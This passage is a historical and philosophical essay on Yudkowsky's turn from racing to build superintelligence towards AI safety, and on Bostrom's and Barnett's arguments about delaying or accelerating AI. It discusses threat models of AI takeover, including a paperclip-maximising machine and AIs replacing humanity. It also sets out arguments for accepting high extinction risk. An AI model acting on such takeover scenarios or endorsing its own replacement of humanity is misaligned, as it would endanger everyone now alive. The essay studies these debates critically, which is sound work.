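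*That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008) describes the seemingly minor doubt that eventually led Yudkowsky to abandon the benevolence premise. In 2000 he still thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer not to be killed even if life was meaningless. Even if nobody in a meaningless universe would be obliged to respect their wishes, these people would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that promised to spare them. He had believed that nobody could have good grounds for such a conflict. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably rather live whatever the truth about morality. So he began to work out how programmers could give a morality to an AI that didn't find one by pure logic.

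The work was under way by October 2000, when *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (Yudkowsky, 2000) reported that Yudkowsky had traded comments on Friendly AI with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel on the SL4 list. Goertzel expected an AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the rise would be very rapid, or at least that designers should prepare for that. A month later, Spike Jones observed that speakers on nanotechnology always mentioned safeguards, and asked whether the Institute had an equivalent, such as an off switch (quoted in Atkins, 2000, *Re: Humor*).

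### What *Creating Friendly AI* left to the machine

By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added references to Friendly AI to *The Singularitarian Principles*, which still called for reaching the Singularity as fast as possible. In June he published the full theory in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), arguing that designers should be cautious in the way bridge builders are. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. For AI, this meant assuming that the machine would become superintelligent within weeks or hours, that nobody could pull the plug, and that its programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors.

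He divided the problem into three parts:

- **Content:** the AI makes a particular decision correctly.
- **Acquisition:** the AI can learn what is friendly.
- **Structure:** the AI wants to learn it.

Yudkowsky thought that only structure was unique to Friendly AI, and that designers had to build it in. With that structure in place, a more intelligent AI would be better at learning friendliness, "if the AI wants to acquire Friendliness". This condition was a change from 1999, when he had called altruism the default state of intelligence. He still expected intelligence to supply most of the moral knowledge, but he no longer expected it to supply the motive for seeking that knowledge.

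Yudkowsky had also moved towards Bostrom's view. Bostrom had proposed in 1998 to give a superintelligence strong moral drives, and Yudkowsky had called this exactly the wrong answer. He still rejected "endless lists of proscriptions", but he now wanted the AI to avoid causing involuntary pain or death and to try to fulfil people's requests.

Much of his optimism remained. He thought the first superintelligence would have nearly absolute physical power, and that this might be safe because it would lack the evolved human tendency to abuse power. He expected a well-designed AI to correct its programmers' philosophical mistakes. He didn't think it would be very hard to make friendliness survive programming errors, provided the AI could rewrite its own code. Nobody had built a system on which to test any of this. His view of governments had not changed either. The policy chapter's headings give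 regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) a minus sign and "selective support" a plus sign.

### Speed against safety on the mailing lists

Eugene Leitl, who had complained in 1996 that the Singularity distracted people from cryonics, thought building such AIs was reckless. In a message that Yudkowsky (2001) answered in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, he wrote that he didn't care what the AIs wanted, only that they would be big, fast and growing exponentially, and he expected them to have their own agendas if they were subject to evolution. He asked the people building them whether they were "just generically unreasonable". Yudkowsky replied with links to his material on Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI* he partly agreed with Leitl, writing that evolving a population of AIs would make friendliness substantially harder.

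In June 2002 Yudkowsky was still judging people by what they did to bring the Singularity closer. Goertzel had defended the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a celebrated writer on the Singularity, for helping the public understand it. Yudkowsky (2002) replied on SL4, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, that Kurzweil only predicted the Singularity and was not trying to "accelerate or improve" it. He would withhold his congratulations until Kurzweil urged students to enter relevant professions or funded research on modelling the brain. These steps might have sped up AI but had little to do with making it safe.

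By May 2003, SL4 subscribers were arguing about whether governments could help. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, thought a ban was impossible and that unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe, because wealthy institutions would have motives to cut corners. In *RE: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he responded to objections to regulation, including that rules would hold back the projects that obeyed them and let a careless project win. He argued that an outlaw project would have to hide its computers and staff, while the others could draw on government money, at a time when the US federal budget was about $2.3 trillion. He accepted that someone might use AI to make grey goo despite the rules, but he thought regulation was worth that added risk because he put the probability of unsafe AI without it close to 1.

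Yudkowsky replied by asking Hibbard to name one specific, enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no advocate of regulation had yet met this challenge. Hibbard answered that his case was based on the danger of unregulated AI, and that he did not claim to have all the answers about how to regulate it. Hibbard's *SIAI critique* says that he later drafted a regulation at the Institute's request. The challenge was a reasonable test of a policy, but an advocate's failure to meet it showed only that they had not yet designed a good rule, just as nobody had yet designed a Friendly AI.

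Goertzel thought the disagreement depended mainly on how quickly AI would improve. Gradual improvement would leave time for peer review and regulation, but if one project made a breakthrough and its machine improved itself within days, safety would depend on what the project had already built in.

### The break of 2002

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that in 2001 he saw Friendly AI as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". He had given up the open-source project but still wanted to start with his best idea at the time. He thought changing his mind gradually had done harm, because he could admit a 10 per cent chance of having been wrong, then 20 per cent, and patch the plan each time. He believed one large admission would have made him rethink everything.

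Yudkowsky traces the large admission to a science fiction story he was trying to write. The plot relied on a mindless physical effect that brought about a chosen outcome by constraining the events leading up to it. He had been thinking of evolution and human intelligence as opposites. The effect gave him a third example and made him ask what all three had in common. He settled on the idea of an optimisation process, which narrows the future to a small range of possibilities.

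In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he described how such a process works in a mind. A model predicts which actions lead to which outcomes, and a utility function scores the outcomes. The model can be accurate whatever outcomes the function scores highly, so the same machinery can pursue any goal. Applying this to his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for no purpose and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as "computers without programs to run". He didn't explain the steps, but presumably a machine looking for the meaning of life would first collect resources useful for any goal, and if it never found a meaning, it would keep collecting them.

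Yudkowsky traced the failure partly to a mistake about the word "right". His old argument had ignored the possibility that life is meaningless, on the grounds that every outcome would then have a utility of zero. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), he noticed that the possibility could be ignored just as well if every outcome had a utility of 100, since only differences between outcomes affect a choice. The larger error was to assume that whatever humans mean by "right" must compel any mind that works it out. He had overlooked the possibility that no argument compels every mind and that human lives still matter to humans. Fabulich had pointed out much the same gap in 1999.

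Yudkowsky also thought he had used his ignorance and the shortage of time as a reason to proceed with the best ideas available. He came to believe that people who don't know the rules can't estimate the penalty for not knowing them. He compared himself to someone about to step onto ground that is blank on the map and may hide a land mine. A good reason for hurrying doesn't make the ground safer. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he could have saved himself only by refusing to move until he knew the ground was safe.

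He thought he had overlooked this because he had never really believed that nature was "allowed to kill me". He wore a seat belt and knew he could die, but he had treated humanity's future as indestructible. He wrote in *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) that he had once believed human extinction "was not allowed". He had also compared his project with its rivals as though the best one were bound to succeed, but even the best might fall far short of what was needed.

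### Which premises survived

Yudkowsky replaced the benevolence premise with the thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently, now usually called the orthogonality thesis. Hibbard had written in 2003, "Values and intelligence are independent." The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones developers are likely to build. To conclude that a hurried project would probably be fatal, Yudkowsky also needed the claim that only a small fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival. Someone can accept the orthogonality thesis and still argue that developers will try to give AI such goals and succeed.

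A commenter called Roko objected to *My Naturalistic Awakening* on different grounds, arguing that not every mind maximises a utility function. Roko also saw no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become maximisers. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers. This is a good objection to treating every future AI as a simple maximiser, but it doesn't restore the old premise, because other kinds of minds aren't guaranteed to have good goals either.

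The five premises fared differently:

| Premise | After the change |
|---|---|
| Benefit | It survives if the superintelligence is aligned, meaning that its goals are good for people. |
| Cost of delay | It survives on the same condition, since waiting costs lives only if the machine would have saved them. |
| Competing danger | The danger may be real, but an unaligned machine offers no protection from it. |
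| Benevolence | It falls. A superintelligence need not be kind, and if it kills people there is no reason to assume it is right. |
| No safe slowing | It survives as a view of governments, though Yudkowsky now saw good reason to hold back his own project. |

Yudkowsky had come to believe that *a*, the chance that AI destroys humanity, was close to 100 per cent for any machine built on his old plan. The chance of survival, (1 − *n*) × (1 − *a*), was then close to zero even if nanotechnology posed no danger, so there was no point in rushing to build such a machine before nanotechnology arrived.

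Yudkowsky still believed that caution can kill. In *Raised in Technophilia* he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful drugs but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. But unlike a harmful drug, which regulators can withdraw, a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave nobody to withdraw it.

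In 2008, Yudkowsky still thought his younger self had been mostly right about the harm governments do when they regulate technology, but by 2025 he was calling for a ban on superintelligence.

### The Institute's change of aim

The Singularity Institute's plans changed along with his views. He recalled that in 2001 it intended to start coding as soon as it had enough money. After he broke with his earlier view, he thought he had to say, "I'm not ready", which he considered terribly difficult in a field that gives status to people with code or a start-up.

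In May 2004 the Institute published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which updated Yudkowsky's account of what a Friendly AI should try to do. He proposed, roughly, that it should work out what people would want if they were better informed and had thought the matter through. This replaced his 1999 commitment to doing what was right even if that might require humans to die.

By 2013 the Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was recruiting people to do safety research. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said that AI builders would need to consider safety from the start. He knew of no technique for turning a powerful system "built of arbitrary stuff" into a Friendly AI, and thought it too optimistic to count on one. In the 1990s he had wanted a superintelligence by any method that looked like it might work.

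### Rivals and the ticking clock

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, raised the most practical objection in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He argued that a small group trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer methods was unlikely to finish first, and so was unlikely to affect humanity's future. He would rather have a machine that would "only probably kill us" than one whose makers had never considered safety. He advised making the first powerful AI as safe as possible, since that was probably the one that would matter.

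Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, and that beating other risks mattered only to someone who could offer a better result. But his reasoning allowed a dangerous launch when the alternative was worse. He wrote that if doom was 99.9 per cent probable, people should use a design they knew had a 1 per cent chance of working.

This brought back the competing-danger premise, with careless AI projects in place of nanotechnology. A commenter called Yvain2 asked how much safety research was needed before going at full speed would have a better expected result than doing more research. Carl Shulman thought it was not wrong to cut some precautions because a rival was more reckless, but warned that people went wrong when they applied this reasoning in a biased way. Yudkowsky replied to Legg that researchers could not see what the problem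 required until they stopped thinking about rivals and time pressure. That may be good advice for research, but it leaves open what a developer should do if a careless rival is about to finish.

Alex U, another commenter, worried that the new caution could justify delaying any powerful technology until its makers had proved it completely safe. Since such proof is practically impossible, they would keep theorising until someone less careful went ahead. Nesov's 1 per cent example partly answers this, because it shows that he was not asking for certainty. He wanted developers to have some positive reason to think a design would work, beyond being unable to prove that it would fail.

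### An account written afterwards

Yudkowsky wrote the posts about six years after the break, and he warned readers about his memory. He could hardly bear to reread his old writing, people who had been present had already corrected him once, and he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year". One commenter remembered the change mostly happening about a year earlier. *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, gives this some support, since it already discusses the possibility that an AI asked to solve a mathematical problem would turn the Solar System into computing hardware and kill everyone.

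Other evidence suggests that the break was less complete than he remembered. Another commenter quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said that he would like to see research on enhancing human intelligence, but that humanity wasn't paying enough attention to support it and "Moore's Law goes on ticking". He was still worried about time running out around when, by his own account, he realised that he had to stop.

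Yudkowsky also oversimplified his early views. He wrote in 2008 that his attitudes had assumed progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". But in 1999 he had recognised the danger and was willing to accept it. He told the Extropians list that how a superintelligence would treat humans was a coin flip, and argued for going ahead anyway. His six posts on his change of mind mostly describe him finding his own mistakes. They don't mention Bostrom, den Otter or Fabulich, who had put several of the decisive objections to him by the end of 1999.

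He told the story this way to persuade other AI developers to stop and think. A commenter named Cormac asked how much such large past failures had reduced his confidence in his current thinking, and remarked that he still wrote like someone who had never admitted a failure. Yudkowsky later told readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and was unsure whether the same applied to 2002 and 2003. The work he disowned includes *Creating Friendly AI* as well as the argument for haste.

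## Counting the lives lost to delay, and Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste"

After 2002 Yudkowsky thought that a badly designed superintelligence would save nobody, but he still accepted that a good one would save lives and that people would die waiting for it. In the early 2000s Bostrom calculated the loss from delay. His figure was vastly larger than the 150,000 deaths a day that Yudkowsky had cited, but he argued that anyone who holds the moral view behind it should put safety ahead of speed.

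The moral argument about lives lost to delay assumes that the deaths are bad, that superintelligence would have prevented them, and that the delay, rather than something else, causes them.

The deaths caused by a delay in AI happen in the period when the technology would otherwise have been saving people. If a cure for ageing reaches people in 2051 instead of 2050, the delay's victims are the people who die in that extra year and whom the cure would have saved. At 150,000 deaths a day, there would be about 55 million of them, provided the cure worked for every cause of death. If superintelligence could prevent only half of these deaths, and there was only an even chance that it would, the expected loss would be about 14 million lives.

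The third claim is weaker for some deaths than for others. Many people die of diseases that doctors can already cure, because they can't afford the treatment or live too far from a clinic. A superintelligence might help them, but money or a better government would too, so a delay in building it is at most one of several causes of their deaths.

### The dragon

Some writers deny even the first claim, at least for old people, because they say ageing is natural and gives life structure. Bostrom (2005) answered them in *The fable of the dragon tyrant*, a story about a dragon that demands ten thousand people every evening, always the old, and later a hundred thousand. The king builds a railway to deliver them, and his adviser on morality says that being eaten fulfils human nature. Then scientists find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales. After a small boy asks for his granny back at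 a public hearing, the country spends twelve years building a missile that kills the dragon. The king's first regret is that they could have done it five or ten years earlier.

The dragon stands for ageing. In the moral, Bostrom wrote that if a cure took 25 years instead of 24, more people than live in Canada would die as a result, at about 70 a minute. The comparison is correct, since that rate is about 37 million deaths a year and Canada then had about 32 million people. At 100,800 deaths a day, the rate is about two-thirds of Yudkowsky's, presumably because Bostrom counted only deaths from ageing.

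The story leaves more room for caution than its moral does. A week before the planned launch, the chief scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back by about four years. The king sends her away to check everything again. At 100,000 deaths a day, a four-year delay would mean 146 million deaths, so he is right if the extra week lowers the chance of a miss by more than about half a percentage point (700,000 ÷ 146 million = 0.48 per cent).

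In the fable, the king hurries the research but not the launch, and even if the missile missed, his people could try again. The fable is a good argument for spending more on ageing research but a weaker one for rushing AI development, because AI might wipe people out and ageing research is very unlikely to.

### Is delay a kind of killing?

Philosophers distinguish doing harm from merely allowing it. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) point out in *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that if the difference had no moral weight, people should be outraged at their own failure to prevent the deaths of millions of poor children. Anyone who says that delaying a cure is killing would therefore have to say the same of much of ordinary life, including most spending on luxuries.

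The entry includes a famous pair of cases by the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought that Smith behaved no worse than Jones. Even if he was right, a developer who asks for another year of safety tests is not in Jones's position. Jones wants the boy dead and could save him at no risk to anyone, while the developer wants nobody dead and fears that releasing the AI sooner could kill people.

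Blocking a cure is more serious than failing to speed it up. In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) proposed that withdrawing aid counts as killing if the aid was already working, complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if it was still in progress and needed more from the person who withdrew it. By this test, a company that stops work on its own unfinished superintelligence at most lets people die, whereas someone who shut down a finished system that was keeping people alive by itself would kill them. A government ban on unfinished research is harder to classify, because the government would be stopping someone else's work.

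Martin Delaney, an AIDS trial patient quoted on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, compared himself to a passenger in a crashing plane who straps on a parachute, only for an official to tear it off because it lacks an approval sticker. This is a powerful argument for letting dying patients try untested drugs, because the passenger will die anyway and risks only his own life. But someone who launches an untested superintelligence also risks the lives of healthy people, including children, who have not agreed to it.

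### The arithmetic of possible lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, extended the count from existing people to people who might never exist. He argued that stars are already giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives, so every moment before humanity settles space means fewer such lives. He estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he took to contain about 10¹³ stars.

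With advanced nanotechnology, he assumed, a civilisation could build computers around a star that performed 10⁴² operations a second. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people. As a more conservative alternative, he supposed that ten billion biological humans could live around an average star. If each person lives for about a century, the figures work out as follows:

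| | Simulated people | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People in the supercluster at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Possible lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

The last row comes from dividing the row above by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century. Bostrom gave the second figure as "over" 10¹³, which is correct. He rounded the first up to 10²⁹ and later called it "more than" 10²⁹, which is about three times too high. The error doesn't affect his argument, which requires only that the numbers be huge. He had also set aside another researcher's estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, a hundred million times larger than his own, because it assumed that people could make productive use of everything now going to waste.

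Even on the conservative estimate, bringing space settlement forward by one second would create about 30 trillion lives, while fewer than two people die each second on Earth. To a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, this seems to make faster technology more valuable than almost any other cause.

### Why safety outranks speed

Bostrom then argued that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technology. An existential catastrophe could prevent humanity from ever settling space, and all the value of doing so would be lost. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically delay or hasten technology by only years or decades. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

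He did not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that the resources of space will last for *T* years, that humanity has a chance *p* of surviving to use them, and that settlement comes *d* years late. The expected value of the future is then proportional to *p* × (*T* − *d*). Raising *p* by 0.01 makes up for any delay shorter than

*d* = 0.01 × *T* ÷ (*p* + 0.01).

If *T* is a billion years and survival is already 99 per cent likely, this gives ten million years. If survival is only 50 per cent likely, it gives nearly twenty million, because a delay makes no difference in the futures where humanity dies out anyway. "Over 10 million years" is therefore a low estimate. By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay loses at most about one hundred-millionth of the future's value, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than roughly one in a hundred million.

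The result depends on giving lives in the distant future the same weight as lives today. Bostrom wrote that delay would still waste an enormous amount even with some discounting of future goods. But discounting can change how delay compares with safety. At a constant discount rate of 1 per cent a year, each year of delay takes about 1 per cent off the value of everything that follows, so a one-percentage-point gain in safety justifies waiting only a year or two. Utilitarians usually reject such discounting because it makes a person matter less merely for living later.

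The calculation also does not show that a delay would make anyone safer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, Bostrom favoured building superintelligence soon, though with great care, because it could protect humanity from nanotechnology. This is consistent with "Astronomical Waste", where speed is valuable as a means to safety. He wrote that a superintelligence could eliminate disease and poverty and give people an indefinite lifespan, and that it was hard to think of a problem it could not at least help to solve. However, his argument for building it soon did not mention the people who would die in the meantime.

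He also described how such a project could go wrong. The builders might make a machine that served only themselves, or give it a badly chosen goal, such as manufacturing paperclips. It might then turn the Earth, and more and more of space, into paperclip factories. More subtly, the machine might create a world that seemed desirable to its designers but had irreversibly lost something essential to human life.

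### People who are already alive

The ten-million-year figure is based on the impersonal view, on which people who might come to exist as a result of a choice count as well as those who already exist. On a person-affecting view, the only people who count are those who already exist or will exist whatever anyone chooses. In practice this means little more than the people now alive because, as Bostrom explained in a footnote, any action that significantly affects the future will change which sperm fertilises which egg, and so which people come into existence.

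Bostrom considered two versions of the person-affecting case. In the first, nobody now alive will live to benefit from space settlement. Sudden extinction would then take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years in total. He placed this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically take priority over everything else.

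But some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the new technology for billions of subjective years. Bostrom thought forecasts were too unreliable for anyone to put the chance below about 1 per cent. He left open whether so much extra life would keep adding to well-being, since money adds less and less once basic needs are met. If it would, people alive today could gain enormously, but only if they live until the technology arrives. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Someone who takes the impersonal view should always choose safety over speed when they conflict.

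A one-percentage-point risk of extinction, applied to six billion people, amounts to 60 million expected deaths. At 150,000 deaths a day, about as many people die every thirteen months. If every death is equally bad and superintelligence would prevent all ordinary deaths, then by this rough calculation, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth thirteen months of delay instead of ten million years. Bostrom returned to this trade-off in 2026 with a much fuller model.

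Philosophers still disagree about which view is right. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes people who think extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves from people who think the loss of everything that would have followed is also bad. Derek Parfit, who held the second view, thought the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing all of it was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. Torres disagrees, holding that nobody would be left to be harmed by humanity's absence.

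### If AI takes humanity's place

Both sides of that disagreement usually assume that no one would replace humanity if it went extinct. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, questioned this in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 11 February 2025. He argued that an asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave the future empty, but AIs that killed humanity would still exist and could settle space themselves. If their lives were as valuable as human lives, an impartial utilitarian would consider very little of the future's value lost. He concluded that people who invoke "Astronomical Waste" to argue for delaying AI are mostly relying on a preference for the human species. He allowed that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay for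 other reasons, such as believing that AIs would not be conscious.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, called such an event a "catastrophe of replacement". Unlike Yudkowsky in 1999, he did not suggest that humans should accept it. He called it an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but thought the risk should be weighed against the lives that faster medical progress could save. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay that cut it by one point.

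His figure of nearly a billion deaths in that decade is too high. Ten years at 150,000 deaths a day comes to about 550 million, and even 200,000 a day would come to only 730 million. His two conclusions still follow if we count only people now alive. A risk of ten percentage points to eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, more than the 55 million in a year of delay. A risk of one percentage point amounts to 80 million, fewer than the 550 million in a decade of delay.

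Barnett, however, describes Bostrom's argument too narrowly when he writes that it concerned only risks that would permanently eliminate all intelligent life on Earth. Bostrom's definition of an existential risk also covers outcomes that "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This would include a highly intelligent AI filling the galaxy with paperclip factories. Barnett is right that a flourishing AI civilisation would not be the loss Bostrom calculated, because Bostrom wrote of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and not of humans. But Barnett's argument requires the AIs that replace humanity to create a flourishing civilisation, and their ability to defeat humans does not show that they would.

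Barnett regards doubts about machine consciousness as a prejudice in favour of biology, but a person can believe that computers could be conscious and still doubt that these particular AIs would live well. Dylan Richardson, replying to the 2026 essay, suggested that their experiences might be brief and disconnected, or mostly painful. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an earlier essay by Barnett, suggested trusting humans more because people who reflect carefully on their values may reach conclusions similar to one's own. The commenter acknowledged that this reason is modest, and it gives little reason to trust people who never reflect.

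A commenter called Denkenberger gave the most forceful reply, pointing out that Barnett's argument works only if the human and AI futures are almost exactly equal in value. When the future may contain 10²³ lives, even a tiny difference between them outweighs eight billion deaths. Barnett answered that humans will probably lose control eventually, so preventing a takeover now might only postpone it. Denkenberger replied that "probably" is not enough. If humans had a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control for good, and the AI future were worthless, the expected loss from a takeover would still be 10¹⁴ lives, more than ten thousand times the present population.

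This shows that the stakes are enormous, but not that delay is better. If the AI future might be better than the human one, the same multiplication could favour moving faster. Denkenberger relied on the judgment that most people expect the AI future to be worse. Barnett thinks nobody can predict such distant effects, and he would decide by the nearer ones. Another commenter, Charlie Guthmann, objected that Barnett could not plead ignorance about the harms "and then assume the benefits are guaranteed". Those benefits are uncertain, since new medicines take years to test and people keep smoking even though they know it is dangerous.

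Uncertainty about which future is better can also be a reason to wait. On the impersonal view, a ten-year delay would lose about one hundred-millionth of the future, so even a small chance of learning whether AI successors would live good lives, and acting on the answer, could justify it. Barnett doubts that delay would have any lasting effect, and he points to the hundreds of millions of people who could die in the meantime. Those deaths are a serious objection for anyone who gives special weight to people now alive, but on the impersonal view they are tiny compared with the future.

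## Bostrom's 2026 calculation of when to launch superintelligence

"Astronomical Waste" dealt only briefly with people already alive. Bostrom returned to them in February 2026 in a long working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). He asks how high a risk of extinction they should accept for a chance of living much longer, and how long they should wait for safety research to lower that risk. He concludes that they should often accept a high risk and seldom wait more than a few years.

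The Extropians had argued separately about the benefits of superintelligence, the deaths caused by delay, and the odds that a superintelligence would be benevolent. Bostrom combines all three in one formula, so a reader can change a number and see how much that affects the answer.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares AI development to the choice facing a patient with severe heart disease who could have bypass surgery. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which several critics have used. Without surgery, the patient may live for several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up over time. The surgery might kill them, but if it works they gain many healthy years. It might also be better to wait if a better surgeon will soon be available.

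The illness in this comparison is ordinary mortality, with 170,000 people dying each day. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. That is true of everyone now alive, but they would leave descendants, which they could not do if a machine killed everyone.

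The analogy therefore depends on the person-affecting view, and Bostrom considers only existing people throughout the paper. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status. He posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky founded. In a note at the top, he explained that he had planned a companion analysis from the impersonal view but had put it off and might never finish it.

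### Launch now or never

The simplest version of the calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine will give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, the average person would live about another 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

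If the launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*, it gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 years as long as

*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because it never solves ageing, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. The general form uses four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence.
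- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch.
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life before superintelligence.
- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

Launching raises life expectancy, adjusted for quality, whenever

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁)/(*q*₁ · *m*₀).

At a constant death rate *m*, life expectancy is 1/*m*, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400 in the main example. Bostrom's limits on the risk are these:

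| Quality of life after launch | If people then live 1,400 years | If people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

By this rule, someone with 40 years left to live should use the machine that den Otter described to Yudkowsky if the bliss it gives survivors would last more than 400 years, even though it kills its user nine times out of ten. Most people would still refuse, and later versions of Bostrom's calculation allow for some of their reluctance.

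The result also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and almost no risk would be worth taking. Another commenter pointed out that the calculation treats death as the worst outcome, although whoever controlled a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

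### How long to wait

The patient in the analogy can also wait for a better surgeon. To model this, Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. If the risk is *p*₀ today and falls at the continuous rate *k*, the risk at a launch *t* years from now is *p*₀ · e^(−*kt*). A person's expected remaining years are then

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) · (1 − *p*₀ · e^(−*kt*))/*m*₁.

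The part before the plus sign is the time people can expect to live while they wait. The rest is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best date is where *E* stops rising, and setting its slope to zero gives a simple rule. People should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*k* + *m*₀).

With *k* = 0.1, this is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about nine and a half years, to fall to that level. The formula in Bostrom's Appendix A is the same rule solved for the date. His table gives 9.4 years for this case because it uses a fall of exactly 10 per cent a year, which corresponds to a *k* of 0.105.

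The rule balances the risk of launching against the deaths that would occur while waiting. When the risk is 19 per cent, another year of research would cut it by about 1.9 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would lose about as many lives, on average, as it saved.

These are some of the waiting times in the paper:

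| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years where the table has the corrected figure of 31.4. A commenter who reprogrammed the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.

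Waits are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The top row matches Yudkowsky's 1999 statement to den Otter that the probability of a friendly superintelligence was "absolute". If nobody can change that probability, waiting makes sense only if a launch would do more harm than good, which on these numbers requires a risk above 97 per cent.

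One commenter worried that people who followed the model would never launch. If the calculation gave a wait of three years, they could repeat it a year later, when the people then alive still had 40 years left, and get three years again. This would happen only if the risk had not fallen in the meantime. The rule is to launch when the risk falls to a certain level, not after a fixed time, so if research stays on schedule, the second calculation gives two years.

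The death rate is a more serious problem. A constant rate of 1 in 40 would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 62 million a year, because most people are not yet old. With that lower rate in the formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6.5 per cent, which takes about twenty years in the example instead of nine and a half. The true figure would be somewhat less than twenty, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

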